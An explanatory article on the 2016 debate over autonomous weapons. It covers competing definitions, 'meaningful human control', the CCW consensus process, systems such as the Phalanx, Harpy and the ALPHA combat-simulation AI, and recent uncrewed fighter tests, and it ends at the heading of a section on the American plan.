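# AI weapons and the arms race question of 2016: could governments keep control?

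## What did "autonomous weapon" and "human control" mean in 2016?

In 2016, most people used "autonomous weapon" to mean a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces had owned a few such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. They became a public controversy in 2015 and 2016 because the technology had improved and large militaries were openly saying they wanted more autonomy. Computers had become much better at recognising what a camera sees, and small drones had become cheap enough for hobbyists. *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described rapid progress in machine intelligence over the past few years. CNAS's *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (2015) reported that Pentagon leaders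 had called robotics and autonomous systems a key part of a new "offset strategy" to sustain American dominance. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), the defence analysts Scharre and Horowitz listed robotic sentries in South Korea and Russian robots under development to guard missile sites. Nearly 3,000 researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics signed an open letter of July 2015 that called for a ban because they feared an arms race.

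Much of the argument that followed was about definitions. Governments that opposed "autonomous weapons" often meant different machines, and those that promised "human control" meant different amounts of it. Most of these differences emerged in Geneva, at talks on what diplomats called lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

### One attack, step by step

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that American warships have carried since 1980 as a last defence against missiles. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it can by itself search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage targets, and judge whether it has destroyed them.

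Suppose a missile is flying at the ship. The gun's radar searches the sky and detects an echo. The computer compares the echo with criteria that people wrote in advance, to determine whether it is a threat, and tracks it. The next step is the decision to fire. The gun shoots up to 4,500 rounds a minute, enough to empty its 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds. The system then checks whether it has destroyed the missile. All this happens when the threat is seconds from impact. Kunstmann (2025) explains in the Navy article *Close-in Weapons Systems* that the Navy wanted automated responses because people cannot react fast enough.

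The phrases about the "loop" describe what a person does at the moment of decision. With a person in the loop, the machine finds and tracks the missile, but the gun does not fire unless the officer at the console orders it to. With a person on the loop, the officer watches the same display, and the gun fires unless the officer halts it. With people out of the loop, the gun fires and nobody can stop it.

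Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing defensive weapons with a person on the loop, including the American Aegis system on ships and the Patriot on land. They acknowledged that an attack may be over before the supervisor can prevent a mistake. The supervisor can still shut the system down before the next attack, and can do so by hand because the crew is on the same ship or base. Armed forces had used these weapons only to defend bases and vehicles with people in them, and had fired them only at objects, not people.

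Being in the loop also guarantees less control than the phrase suggests. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range never sees it, relies on radar data and identification signals that a computer has processed, and may be unable to recall the missile after launch. Scharre and Horowitz still consider the pilot to be in the loop, because the pilot chose that aircraft, or that group of aircraft, as the target.

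### Three definitions and one drone

Weapons with nobody on the loop were rare. The clearest example was the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (an armed drone that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it). Its operator sends it to a region without knowing which radars are there, and it flies a search pattern and destroys any radar that meets its criteria. Scharre and Horowitz, who believed it was the only loitering munition then in service, compared it with the HARM, an American homing missile that also destroys radars. The HARM has a range of 90 kilometres and flies for about four and a half minutes, so it is useless unless the pilot already knows of a particular radar to shoot at. The Harpy has a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, so it can search for at least 2.7 hours. This longer search over a larger area lets it select a target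 that no person has chosen, even if its sensor is no more sophisticated than the HARM's.

Three definitions were in use. The open letter of 2015 defined autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention. Its definition included, for example, armed quadcopters that hunt for people who fit a description, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the directive that governs such weapons in the American armed forces, uses nearly the same test: a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". It counts as autonomous even if a supervisor can override it. A weapon that attacks only targets, or groups of targets, that a person has selected is semi-autonomous. The Pentagon's 2023 revision kept the quoted wording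 except for the word "human", as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, and it defines an operator as a person.

At the Geneva meeting of April 2016, British diplomats defined a fully autonomous lethal weapon differently, as one "capable of understanding, interpreting and applying high level intent and direction", with a precise grasp of what its commander wants to do. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2016), an account of the meeting by the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, records this wording. Such a machine would decide without human oversight whether to act or abort.

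The three definitions sort existing weapons as follows.

| Definition | Homing missile fired at a chosen radar | Ship's gun firing automatically under supervision | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2015 | Not autonomous | Autonomous, though the letter sought to ban only offensive weapons | Autonomous |
| US directive, 2012 | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous (human-supervised) | Autonomous |
| UK statement, 2016 | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |

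The Harpy is not an autonomous weapon by the British definition because it matches radio signals against a list without understanding anything. A country could therefore build thousands of Harpies, let them choose their own targets, and truthfully tell the United Nations that, by that definition, it had no autonomous weapons and opposed them.

Britain came close to saying this. In a May 2016 letter, printed in Article 36's *UK should clarify policy, support new law on autonomous weapons* (2016), the minister Tobias Ellwood promised that the country would never seek to develop weapons that could operate without any human control. He also opposed a treaty against them, partly because it was "too soon to ban something we simply cannot define". In a January 2017 reply, printed in Article 36's *UK government*, the Foreign Office wrote that such weapons did not exist and were unlikely to for many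 years, "if at all". A promise never to build something that may be impossible restricts a government very little. Article 36, a campaign group, objected in *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* that this futuristic concept left room for weapons much closer to being built, such as the Taranis, a British stealth drone that was testing autonomous target location and engagement. Britain separately promised that its weapons would always be under human control, which might have ruled out a British Harpy, but it had not explained what that control consisted of.

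There were good reasons to define autonomous weapons narrowly. A broad definition would include missile defences that protect sailors and that few people want to ban, and Scharre and Horowitz thought any definition that covered large numbers of existing weapons was almost certainly wrong. But they also expected the first new autonomous weapons to be something like wide-area loitering munitions, which the British wording does not cover. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war, set out a broad definition in *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016). It deliberately included weapons already in use, so that governments could study what made some of them acceptable.

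Other governments also chose definitions that suited them. The American directive treats supervised missile defences as autonomous weapons. But in the American opening statement in Geneva, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Meier (2016) told delegates that two such systems, Patriot and Aegis, were not "lethal autonomous weapons" because the talks were about emerging technologies. At least sixteen states said at that meeting that no such weapons existed yet. One was Israel, which had already sold the Harpy to Turkey, South Korea, India and China. India's delegation complained that the proposed definitions were "self-serving", because their sponsors wanted either to prohibit these weapons or to whitewash them. UNA-UK reported that a House of Lords committee called Britain's definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. Ministers later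 replaced it with a test of "context-appropriate human involvement", and Article 36's *New UK government position on autonomous weapons* welcomed the change.

### What the laws of war ask of an attacker

Anyone who uses a weapon in war has legal duties, whatever the weapon is called. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, sets out the main ones. The United States has not ratified it, but its paper *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) lists distinction and proportionality among the principles that guide US forces.

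Distinction means that attackers must aim at a specific military objective and never at civilians. Whether something is a military objective depends on the circumstances at the time. A bridge, for example, may be one only while tanks are crossing it. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution means that those who plan an attack must verify the target, choose means that spare civilians where they can, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

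For the Harpy, distinction may be manageable, since military radars give off signals that civilian equipment usually does not. Proportionality is harder because a drone that senses radio waves cannot detect whether the radar stands in a desert or beside a block of flats, so the commander has to judge the danger to civilians across the whole search area before launch. Precaution is harder still, because circumstances can change over nearly three hours and, with people out of the loop, nobody can call the weapon off.

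The ICRC and the American government both held that the laws of war bind people. They therefore thought that diplomats, who often asked whether a machine could ever be good enough to "follow the law", were asking the wrong question. The ICRC wrote that nobody can transfer these legal obligations to a machine, and the American paper said the machine itself need not be able to judge whether something is a military objective. The two disagreed about how much a person must know when the weapon strikes, and how recent that knowledge must be.

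### "Meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

Campaigners wanted "meaningful human control over individual attacks", a phrase coined by Article 36, a British organisation that monitors weapons policy. Its managing partner, Richard Moyes, explained the idea in a background paper for the April meeting, Article 36 (2016). Moyes began from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And a person who presses "fire" because a computer says so, without understanding the situation, does not control anything in a substantive sense. Moyes then proposed four elements:

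1. The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, so that its users can understand how it works.
2. The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the place where it will operate.
3. A person makes a timely judgment to use the weapon, and can intervene in time if it operates for long.
4. Somebody is accountable, including those who build the system and supply its information.

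The second element has the most important consequence. Moyes argued that, in equally complex surroundings, a weapon that operates over a larger area or for a longer time is less predictable, and so less under control, because civilians may enter the area or the commander's intentions may change.

This standard permits more than its critics sometimes suggested, because an "attack" in law can include several shots at several objects. A commander could release one weapon against a known group of armoured vehicles in a limited area, but the weapon could not go on to another attack without a fresh human judgment. Moyes worried that autonomy would tempt armies to stretch the word "attack" until one approval covered a whole campaign. On this reasoning, a Harpy might be acceptable over a small, well-watched area but would not be over half a province. Moyes gave no figure for the largest acceptable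 area and admitted that existing law does not supply one.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, offered a rival definition with three requirements: operators make informed, conscious decisions; they know enough to be sure the action is lawful; and the weapon has been properly designed and tested, and its operators properly trained. This definition puts more weight on preparation and less on the chance to intervene later.

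The American standard was "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Meier preferred it because the relationship between people and a weapon runs through its whole development and use, not just the moment of firing. The United States later explained in a paper that the appropriate level can differ by weapon and place. Less human involvement is sometimes better, as with the Phalanx, and such cases will become more common as engineers improve autonomous functions. The United States gave the example of a weapon confined to the grounds of an enemy headquarters, and noted that many states had used weapons that detect enemy radar signals. The Harpy easily meets this standard, provided it passes the review by senior officials that the directive requires for most weapons of this kind.

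So the American standard does not require a person in the loop, although some people in the Pentagon have thought it did. In 2021 an army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said that policy required a human to authorise each engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called the colonel "simply wrong".

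The American paper, like Article 36, held that an operator who reflexively approves whatever the machine recommends is exercising little judgment, and the two sides agreed on this more than they acknowledged. They mainly disagreed because Article 36 wanted a minimum level of human involvement that applied to every attack by every country, while the United States wanted each government to set the level for each weapon.

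Ellwood rejected "meaningful" as almost entirely subjective, and American diplomats made the same complaint. The complaint is fair, but it applies at least as strongly to "appropriate", which the United States promoted for its flexibility. Moyes argued that any adjective would be vague until governments defined the control they had in mind, and that they should do so without delay. A decade later they still had not. In the most recent talks that the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes, several states pressed for binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control", while American delegates again held to "appropriate levels".

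### The treaty and its consensus rule

States discussed these questions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The treaty is a framework to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as the one that bans blinding lasers. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons hoped for a new protocol. By April 2016 the CCW had 123 parties, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

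CCW states decide by consensus, so a proposal passes without a vote if no state formally objects. This gives every state a veto, which helps to keep the major military powers at the table because they cannot be outvoted. Russia used this power in April 2016 without having to block anything. States were about to recommend a formal group of experts for the following year, and a Russian delegate warned that Moscow might withdraw from the consensus if the group became more than a place for discussion, according to Just Security's *The International Discussion Continues* (2016).

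The consensus rule also made definitions matter more. Definitions settle which weapons a treaty covers, and Human Rights Watch (2016) told the meeting that states almost always agree on them last in weapons negotiations. A government that disliked the direction of the talks could hold them up by insisting on a definition first. The rule also favoured wording that each state could interpret in its own way. Most states at the meeting spoke of "meaningful human control", while the United States spoke of "appropriate" judgment. The recommendation that they all accepted referred to "appropriate human involvement with regard to lethal force", which could mean an officer who approves each shot or a programmer who finished work years before.

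States that lose patience with the CCW can negotiate a treaty outside it. In 1996 the CCW produced only a weak revision of its rules on landmines, and Canada started separate negotiations that led to the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions after the CCW failed to deal with them in 2006, and those negotiations produced a treaty two years later. Wareham named this as one route to a ban on autonomous weapons if the CCW dropped the subject.

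## What could aircraft and other weapons do without a person?

By 2016 some machines could carry out a whole attack alone, but only against targets that are easy to recognise, such as a missile flying fast and straight at a ship, or a radar, which can be detected by its transmissions. No armed force was known to have a machine that could reliably tell a gunman from a villager, or fly a combat aircraft through an air battle. Engineers showed early attempts at both that year: a small drone that looked for gunmen in a demonstration on Cape Cod, and ALPHA, a program that flew simulated fighters. Ten years later the US Air Force has uncrewed fighters that launch missiles, although it says a person still decides when they fire.

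### Weapons in service and on trial in 2016

The systems that came up most often in the debate divided the work between machine and crew in different ways.

| System | What it did alone | What people decided | Status in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis (American ships) and Patriot (American, land-based) | Detected, tracked and ranked aircraft and missiles; in automatic mode, also fired | The criteria and the mode; they could halt it | In service |
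| Phalanx (ship's gun) | Every step, from search to checking the kill | When to switch it on; they could halt it | In service |
| Harpy (Israeli loitering munition) | Searched for a radar, chose it and dived | The region and the kinds of radar | In service |
| Brimstone (British anti-tank missile) | Searched an area by radar for a vehicle that matched a stored pattern | The area, or a single vehicle marked with a laser | In service |
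| SGR-A1 (South Korean sentry gun) | Detected and tracked people near the border | Whether to fire, according to its maker; outside accounts disagreed about whether it could also fire by itself | Limited use |
| LRASM (American anti-ship missile) | Steered around defences and picked out its target among other ships | Which ship to attack | In testing |
| Sea Hunter (American uncrewed ship) | Steered itself; its designers meant it to trail submarines | The mission; it had no weapons | First sea trials |
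| Perdix (American miniature drones) | Flew as a swarm, with no leader, and adjusted when drones dropped out | The swarm's tasks; it had no weapons | Tested in October 2016 |

Most of the weapons that could choose a target were built to find missiles, aircraft, radars or armoured vehicles, which reflect or emit signals that a computer can compare with a stored list. The comparison could still go wrong, as when Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003. The sentry gun detected people, but it guarded a border zone that was closed to almost everyone, so it hardly needed to identify them. Sea Hunter and Perdix could navigate by themselves but carried no weapons. Campaigners were worried about a machine that could both navigate by itself and choose targets to attack.

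How autonomous a missile was also depended on what the pilot knew. A pilot who fired several Brimstones at a column of tanks had selected a group of targets, so the missiles were semi-autonomous under the American directive. If the pilot fired them into an area where tanks might turn up, the same missiles were autonomous weapons.

Press accounts tended to leave out the crew's role. Rosenberg and Markoff (2016), in *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'*, a front-page article in the New York Times, wrote that the Pentagon had tested missiles that can "decide what to attack" and had built ships that stalk submarines over thousands of miles without human help. They named neither the missiles nor the ships, but LRASM and Sea Hunter fit the descriptions best. The crew launching LRASM picks the target ship beforehand, and the missile then has to find that ship even if jamming has cut off its communications.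 Sea Hunter had barely started its trials and had not yet shown that it could follow a submarine.

### A drone that looked for gunmen

People are much harder to recognise than radars. In August 2016 engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, flew a small unarmed drone around a replica of a Middle Eastern village on Cape Cod, Massachusetts, where half a dozen men with imitation AK-47s pretended to be insurgents. Anyone could have bought the six-rotor drone online, but its software was new. It had been in development for about a year, and Rosenberg and Markoff described it as a variation on the human and facial recognition programs that American intelligence agencies use.

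People decided when the drone took off and told it where to go and what to look for. It then worked out for itself how to carry out the order. It scanned the village with its camera, and when it picked out a man standing in the shadows, a purple rectangle appeared around him on the engineers' video feed. If it could not identify something quickly, it changed course and moved closer. It followed moving cars and found men hiding along walls. It also correctly classified a photographer who crouched and pointed a camera at it as no threat, a situation in which soldiers have made fatal mistakes. But on one pass over the village mosque, it had trouble distinguishing a minaret from an armed man.

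The drone could search, identify and track, but it did not perform the last two steps, the decision to fire and the shot. Rosenberg and Markoff thought these would be easy to add, since weapons that hit only certain kinds of targets already existed. They thought it would be harder to make a machine predictable enough to be safe and flexible enough to cope when the situation changes. For example, an armed drone that made the same mistake with the minaret might have fired at a mosque.

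The test was also small, with a handful of role-players, and journalists were watching that day. The article gives no error rate. The legal problem was easier than it would be in a war, because every man with a rifle in the Cape Cod test was playing an insurgent. In a real village a policeman, a guard or a farmer may carry one. Recognising a rifle is therefore only part of applying the principle of distinction, which depends on who these people are and what they are doing.

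General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, estimated in 2016 that the United States was about a decade away from being able to build a robot that could decide on its own whom to kill and when, but said the country had no intention of building one. Other technology was further behind. An F-35 pilot said the aircraft, America's newest fighter, had a voice command system that was useful for little besides changing radio channels.

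### How ALPHA decided to fire

The program ALPHA commanded a group of fighter aircraft in a battle against other fighters. Psibernetix, a company founded by recent University of Cincinnati graduate Nick Ernest, began developing it with the Air Force Research Laboratory in May 2015. Its first job was to play the enemy in a simulator so that pilots could practise against it. In *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control*, Ernest and Cohen (2016) explained how it worked and hoped that programs like it would eventually fly uncrewed aircraft alongside crewed ones.

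Ernest and Cohen argued for using a machine mainly because of its speed. Fighters approach each other at more than 1,500 miles an hour. A person takes 0.15 to 0.30 seconds just to react to something they see, and in that time the aircraft come 100 to 200 metres closer. Planning and coordinating with other pilots takes longer still. Ernest and Cohen thought the need for speed also ruled out flying such aircraft by remote control.

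ALPHA ran on fuzzy logic, a way of writing rules with labels that can be partly true. An ordinary program might label an enemy "near" at 19 miles and "far" at 21. In fuzzy logic, the enemy can be partly near and partly far, in proportions that change gradually with distance. The programmer defines a few such labels for each input and writes an if-then rule for every combination.

The trouble is that each added input multiplies the number of rules. With three labels for each input, four inputs need 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 rules. ALPHA used over 150 inputs in its test mission, including the position, speed and acceleration of the aircraft, the estimated range of missiles, and the number of shots the enemy had taken. A single set of rules for 150 inputs would need 3¹⁵⁰ rules, or about 4 followed by 71 zeros.

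Psibernetix therefore split the problem into a tree of small rule sets, each of which made one minor judgment and passed the result on. The main branches covered high-level tactics, firing, evasion, awareness of the situation, and "defensiveness", which measured how much danger an aircraft was in from each enemy. The defensiveness branch had two layers:

1. The first rule set took the horizontal distance to the enemy and the altitudes of both aircraft, and worked out an effective range.
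2. The second combined that range with the enemy's bearing and how fast the enemy was turning, and produced a score from 0 to 100 per cent.

With three labels for each input, the two layers need 27 rules each, or 54 in total. One combined set for the same five measurements would need 243. The difference becomes much larger as inputs are added. But dividing the rules may cause the program to miss a connection between two facts in different branches, a risk Ernest and Cohen acknowledged.

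They gave one example of a firing rule, which in plain words is to fire the missile if the launch computer has moderate confidence in the shot and the accuracy of kill shots in this mission is very high. They did not publish the numbers behind the rule, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the launch computer gives the shot a 60 per cent chance of hitting, which the program counts as "moderate" to a degree of 0.7 and "high" to a degree of 0.3. Suppose also that nearly all earlier shots have hit, which counts as "very high" accuracy to a degree of 0.9. Both conditions have to hold, and fuzzy logic commonly combines them by taking the smaller number, so the rule supports firing with a strength of 0.7. Neighbouring rules, such as the one for high confidence, add their own support for firing or for waiting. The program weighs all the rules together and launches if the case for firing is strong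 enough.

The condition about accuracy made ALPHA adapt during a fight. If the enemy kept dodging its missiles, the accuracy figure fell, and ALPHA no longer took moderately promising shots. It then changed the range at which it fired, to avoid wasting its few missiles.

Neither condition in the rule requires a person's consent or a lawful target. ALPHA controlled the movement and firing of every aircraft on its side. If its missiles had been real, it would have been an autonomous weapon under the American directive. It did not face the hardest part of distinction, though, because the mission had no ground targets, no friendly aircraft to escort and no airliners to avoid.

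People wrote some of the rules, and a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates breeding, tuned them. A second Psibernetix program, EVE, produced a population of slightly different ALPHAs and ran each one in its own copy of the simulator. It scored the results, made a new generation from the best performers, and repeated. The ALPHAs first fought an older program that the Air Force laboratory had used, and later fought fixed versions of ALPHA itself. They gained points for kills and lost points for missed shots and lost aircraft. They also lost points continuously for defensiveness, because Ernest and Cohen did not want to reward a version that had won only by luck while the enemy was always about to fire. All of this ran on a $500 desktop computer, according to *Beyond video games*, a University of Cincinnati press release (Reilly, 2016).

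Because the rules consist of words, engineers can read them. Ernest and Cohen argued that engineers can also translate the rules into formal logic and have a computer check whether a property holds for every possible starting condition, for example that the program never fires at an aircraft marked as friendly. This would go some way towards the predictable and transparent technology that Moyes of Article 36 wanted, but Ernest and Cohen listed no safety rule that ALPHA had passed in this way. Such a proof also doesn't show that the labels are right. If a sensor marks a friendly aircraft as hostile, a program that passed this check can still shoot it down.

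### Two fighters against four

In the test mission, ALPHA commanded four red fighters against two blue ones. The red aircraft started over a coastline they had to defend, with the blue ones 54 nautical miles (100 kilometres) to the west. All six had the same flight performance. Each blue fighter had four long-range and four short-range missiles, and a radar aircraft covered the whole area for them. Each red fighter had four medium-range missiles and only its own radar, and ALPHA was not given the number of enemies in advance.

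Ernest and Cohen described the red side, which ALPHA controlled, as handicapped. Each red aircraft was at a disadvantage against an opposing one, but as a team red had sixteen useful missiles against eight. Both sides carried sixteen missiles, but eight of the opposing side's were short-range, and those are of little use in combat beyond visual range, which was all the mission covered.

ALPHA used its greater numbers well. In one fight, the two outer red aircraft climbed and approached from wide angles on either side, while the middle pair slowed down and stayed out of reach. The northern aircraft then fired a missile that was not expected to hit. It was meant to force the blue fighters to turn away to survive, which took them towards the southern aircraft. The southern aircraft then fired two missiles to destroy them. Its launch computer reported that the blue fighters could easily evade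 these missiles, but its calculation did not include the first missile, which had already cut off the best escape route. If both shots had missed, the middle pair, by now high and fast, could have attacked next.

In another fight the blue side fired first, and all four of ALPHA's red aircraft survived the opening missiles. One blue fighter then came too close while trying to get a better shot, and a red aircraft behind it turned and fired. When the second blue fighter came to help, another red aircraft moved across their escape route. ALPHA destroyed both blue fighters without losing an aircraft. In each of these fights, a blue pilot who dealt with one red aircraft was exposed to another, a situation that is much easier to create with four aircraft than with two.

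ALPHA's evaluator was Gene Lee, a retired Air Force colonel who had taught pilots how enemies fight and had controlled or flown in thousands of interceptions. Lee watched an early ALPHA fight another version of itself, with heavy losses on both sides. Lee and Psibernetix then worked out tactics to make up for the red side's weaknesses, and red began winning with few or no losses. In October 2015 Lee took manual control of the blue side against the mature ALPHA. Lee had easily beaten the laboratory's older program, but this time was shot down in every one of repeated attempts, without scoring a kill. Lee called ALPHA "the most aggressive, responsive, dynamic and credible AI" seen to date.

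The comparison with the older program is the best evidence in the paper. If the older program also had four aircraft, as it seems to have had, the number of aircraft alone cannot explain why Lee lost to ALPHA. The result shows that a cheap program could coordinate several aircraft against a well-qualified person in a simulator, and do it much better than the software the Air Force had been using.

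The result does not show that ALPHA would have won in the air, or in an even fight. The only opponent Ernest and Cohen name is Lee, who co-wrote the paper and had helped design the tactics. They did not report the number of fights, and they called the human trials preliminary, leaving formal results to later publications. They had also built a simple interface for people to fly against ALPHA, which they wrote gave "a modest, but reasonable" amount of control over two aircraft. They did not say whether Lee used it. If so, some of ALPHA's advantage may have come from Lee's controls.

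### What the press release added and left out

The paper came out in March 2016 and attracted little attention until the university publicised it in June. The press release said ALPHA had beaten "tactical experts" and quoted Lee, who went home from long sessions "tired, drained and mentally exhausted". It did not mention that ALPHA had four aircraft against two. According to Reilly, ALPHA had since beaten other experts, even when its aircraft were slower and less agile. Those must have been later trials, because all the aircraft in the paper flew equally well. The release gave no names, scores or conditions for them.

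The release also overstated ALPHA's speed several times over. It said that the program could take in all the sensor data, map the battle and change its decisions for four aircraft in less than a millisecond. Ernest and Cohen measured 6.5 milliseconds for that whole cycle. They reached a rate of over 1,100 cycles a second, or about 0.9 milliseconds each, only by leaving out the time the computer spent receiving and organising data. The claim that ALPHA could plan 250 times faster than a blink relies on the shorter time, and using the full 6.5 milliseconds reduces the figure to about 40 times.

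A human opponent would hardly notice the difference, since 6.5 milliseconds is still at least twenty times faster than a person's reaction. But speed may matter less in this kind of fight than the publicity implied. Two aircraft that start 100 kilometres apart and approach each other at 1,500 miles an hour take about two and a half minutes to meet, which gives people time to think. They find it difficult, though, to keep track of several missiles and aircraft at once, and ALPHA did this for four aircraft without having to communicate with anyone.

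Kelly Cohen, an aerospace professor and co-author, compared ALPHA's achievement to the chess computer Deep Blue's contest with world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue played Kasparov in public with the same number of pieces, and anyone can replay the games. ALPHA had twice as many fighters, and its creators did not publish a match record. In October, *Genetic Fuzzy Tree AI Beats Tactical Experts in Combat Simulations* (2016), on the website of DSIAC, a Defense Department information centre, repeated the story and added that ALPHA had won with no more computing power than a Raspberry Pi, a miniature computer that costs as little as $35.

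The program ran on a $35 computer, which was arguably more important than its victory. A program that needs so little hardware can go into almost any aircraft, and many countries and companies can afford to develop one.

### From simulators to real aircraft

In 2020, DARPA held a fairer contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials. Several teams trained programs to fly simulated F-16s in close combat with guns only. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot, one aircraft against one, and won every round. But the simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, which no real sensor can do reliably. The program also made head-on gun attacks that safety rules forbid pilots to practise.

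Heron's method also differed from ALPHA's. It used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network goes through an enormous number of simulated fights and gradually adjusts towards whatever wins. People don't write the network's rules and can't simply read them afterwards. The Air Force got a better dogfighter, but without the transparency that Ernest and Cohen had presented as one of the main strengths of their approach.

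In 2023 the Air Force and DARPA moved to real aircraft. AI programs flew the X-62A, an F-16 modified for experiments, in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A, ready to take over, and neither aircraft fired anything. The Air Force did not announce a winner, but the flights showed that software trained largely in simulation could control a real fighter close to another one, where real air and imperfect sensors can expose its mistakes. The X-62A has since used AI and an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet playing the enemy.

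The Air Force plans to take its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed fighters that will accompany crewed ones, into battle. The two types so far are the YFQ-44A Fury, from the defence company Anduril, and the YFQ-42A Vengeance, from General Atomics. Rogoway (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that the Air Force has ordered both into production and wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032. Turkey and Australia have also test-fired missiles from their own uncrewed fighters.

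The Fury was the first CCA to launch a missile, over the Mojave Desert in July 2026. According to Anduril's Mark Shushnar, the aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base, its software took in data on the target's track, and an operator beyond the line of sight gave it the task (Breaking Defense, 2026). *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026) describes that aircraft's launch in November. The Vengeance carried its missile inside its body, which makes the aircraft harder for radar to detect, whereas the Fury carries missiles under its wings.

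Both aircraft fired at a "digital target" that existed only as data. The tests therefore showed that the aircraft could receive an order and release a missile safely. They did not test whether the aircraft's software could recognise an enemy aircraft or tell it from a friendly or civilian one.

Between the two launches, the Air Force also tested control from another cockpit. Crewed fighters first flew beside the two types in the summer of 2026, but their pilots did not control the drones. In early October, an F-22 pilot directed a Fury in flight. The pilot gave what the Air Force called "high-level tactical directives", and the Fury's software worked out the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks, according to D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. A year earlier, an F-22 pilot had used a cockpit tablet to direct an older drone,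 the MQ-20, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls 'CCA Surrogate' Drone from Cockpit* reported. The October flight involved one CCA, while the largest evaluations so far, covered in Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*, involve four.

### Who fires the missile?

When the U.S. Air Force announced the July launch in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, it said that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons". Only a human operator, who keeps command of the aircraft at all times, can decide to release a weapon. This promise is stricter than the American directive, which allows autonomous weapons that have passed a senior review.

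In the same announcement General Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, said that the aircraft "can execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements can be true. A pilot might select one enemy aircraft on a screen and order the CCA to attack it, and the CCA would then manoeuvre into range, prepare the missile and launch it at the right moment. The pilot would have chosen the target, much as a pilot in a crewed fighter does when firing at an aircraft too far away to see. Such a weapon is semi-autonomous, which is also what the Air Force calls these aircraft.

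Whether a person chooses the target depends on how narrow the parameters are, which the announcement does not specify. With broad parameters, a pilot could authorise a CCA to attack any hostile aircraft that enters a certain stretch of sky in the next ten minutes. The Air Force could still describe this as a human decision to release weapons, since a person gave the order. But the software would choose which aircraft to shoot down, which would make the CCA an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's own directive.

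## Were governments in an AI arms race in 2016?

Governments were probably not in an AI arms race in 2016, by the definition that researchers have applied most carefully. The United States, China and Russia were rivals and followed one another's work on autonomous machines. But their military budgets were growing at fairly ordinary rates, and the Pentagon planned to spend less than 1 per cent of its budget on the strategy that was supposed to have started the race. The case that there is an arms race is stronger in 2026, mainly because of the money the Pentagon has requested, though Congress has not approved most of it.

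### What counts as an arms race

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace set out a strict definition of an arms race, which Paul Scharre applied to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). The states must be rivals with roughly comparable capabilities, and each one's defence policy must depend heavily on what the other does. They must be building up because of that rivalry, not for domestic reasons such as jobs in arms factories. Both must also be increasing military spending abnormally fast at the same time. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25.

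A budget that grows by 4.5 per cent a year doubles in about 16 years, compared with about seven years at 10 per cent and three at 25 per cent. The classic arms races are the one between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear build-up of the United States and the Soviet Union. Other scholars set different thresholds, or none, but most look for a rapid rise in spending or forces above the normal level.

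The growth test is hard to apply to AI. Battleships are easy to count, but a program that sorts drone footage may not appear in a defence budget under any recognisable name. The result can also depend on whether one measures a country's whole military budget, as Wallace did, or only its spending on AI and autonomous machines. A small programme can grow quickly without noticeably changing the total, so the two measures can give opposite answers.

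### The American plan

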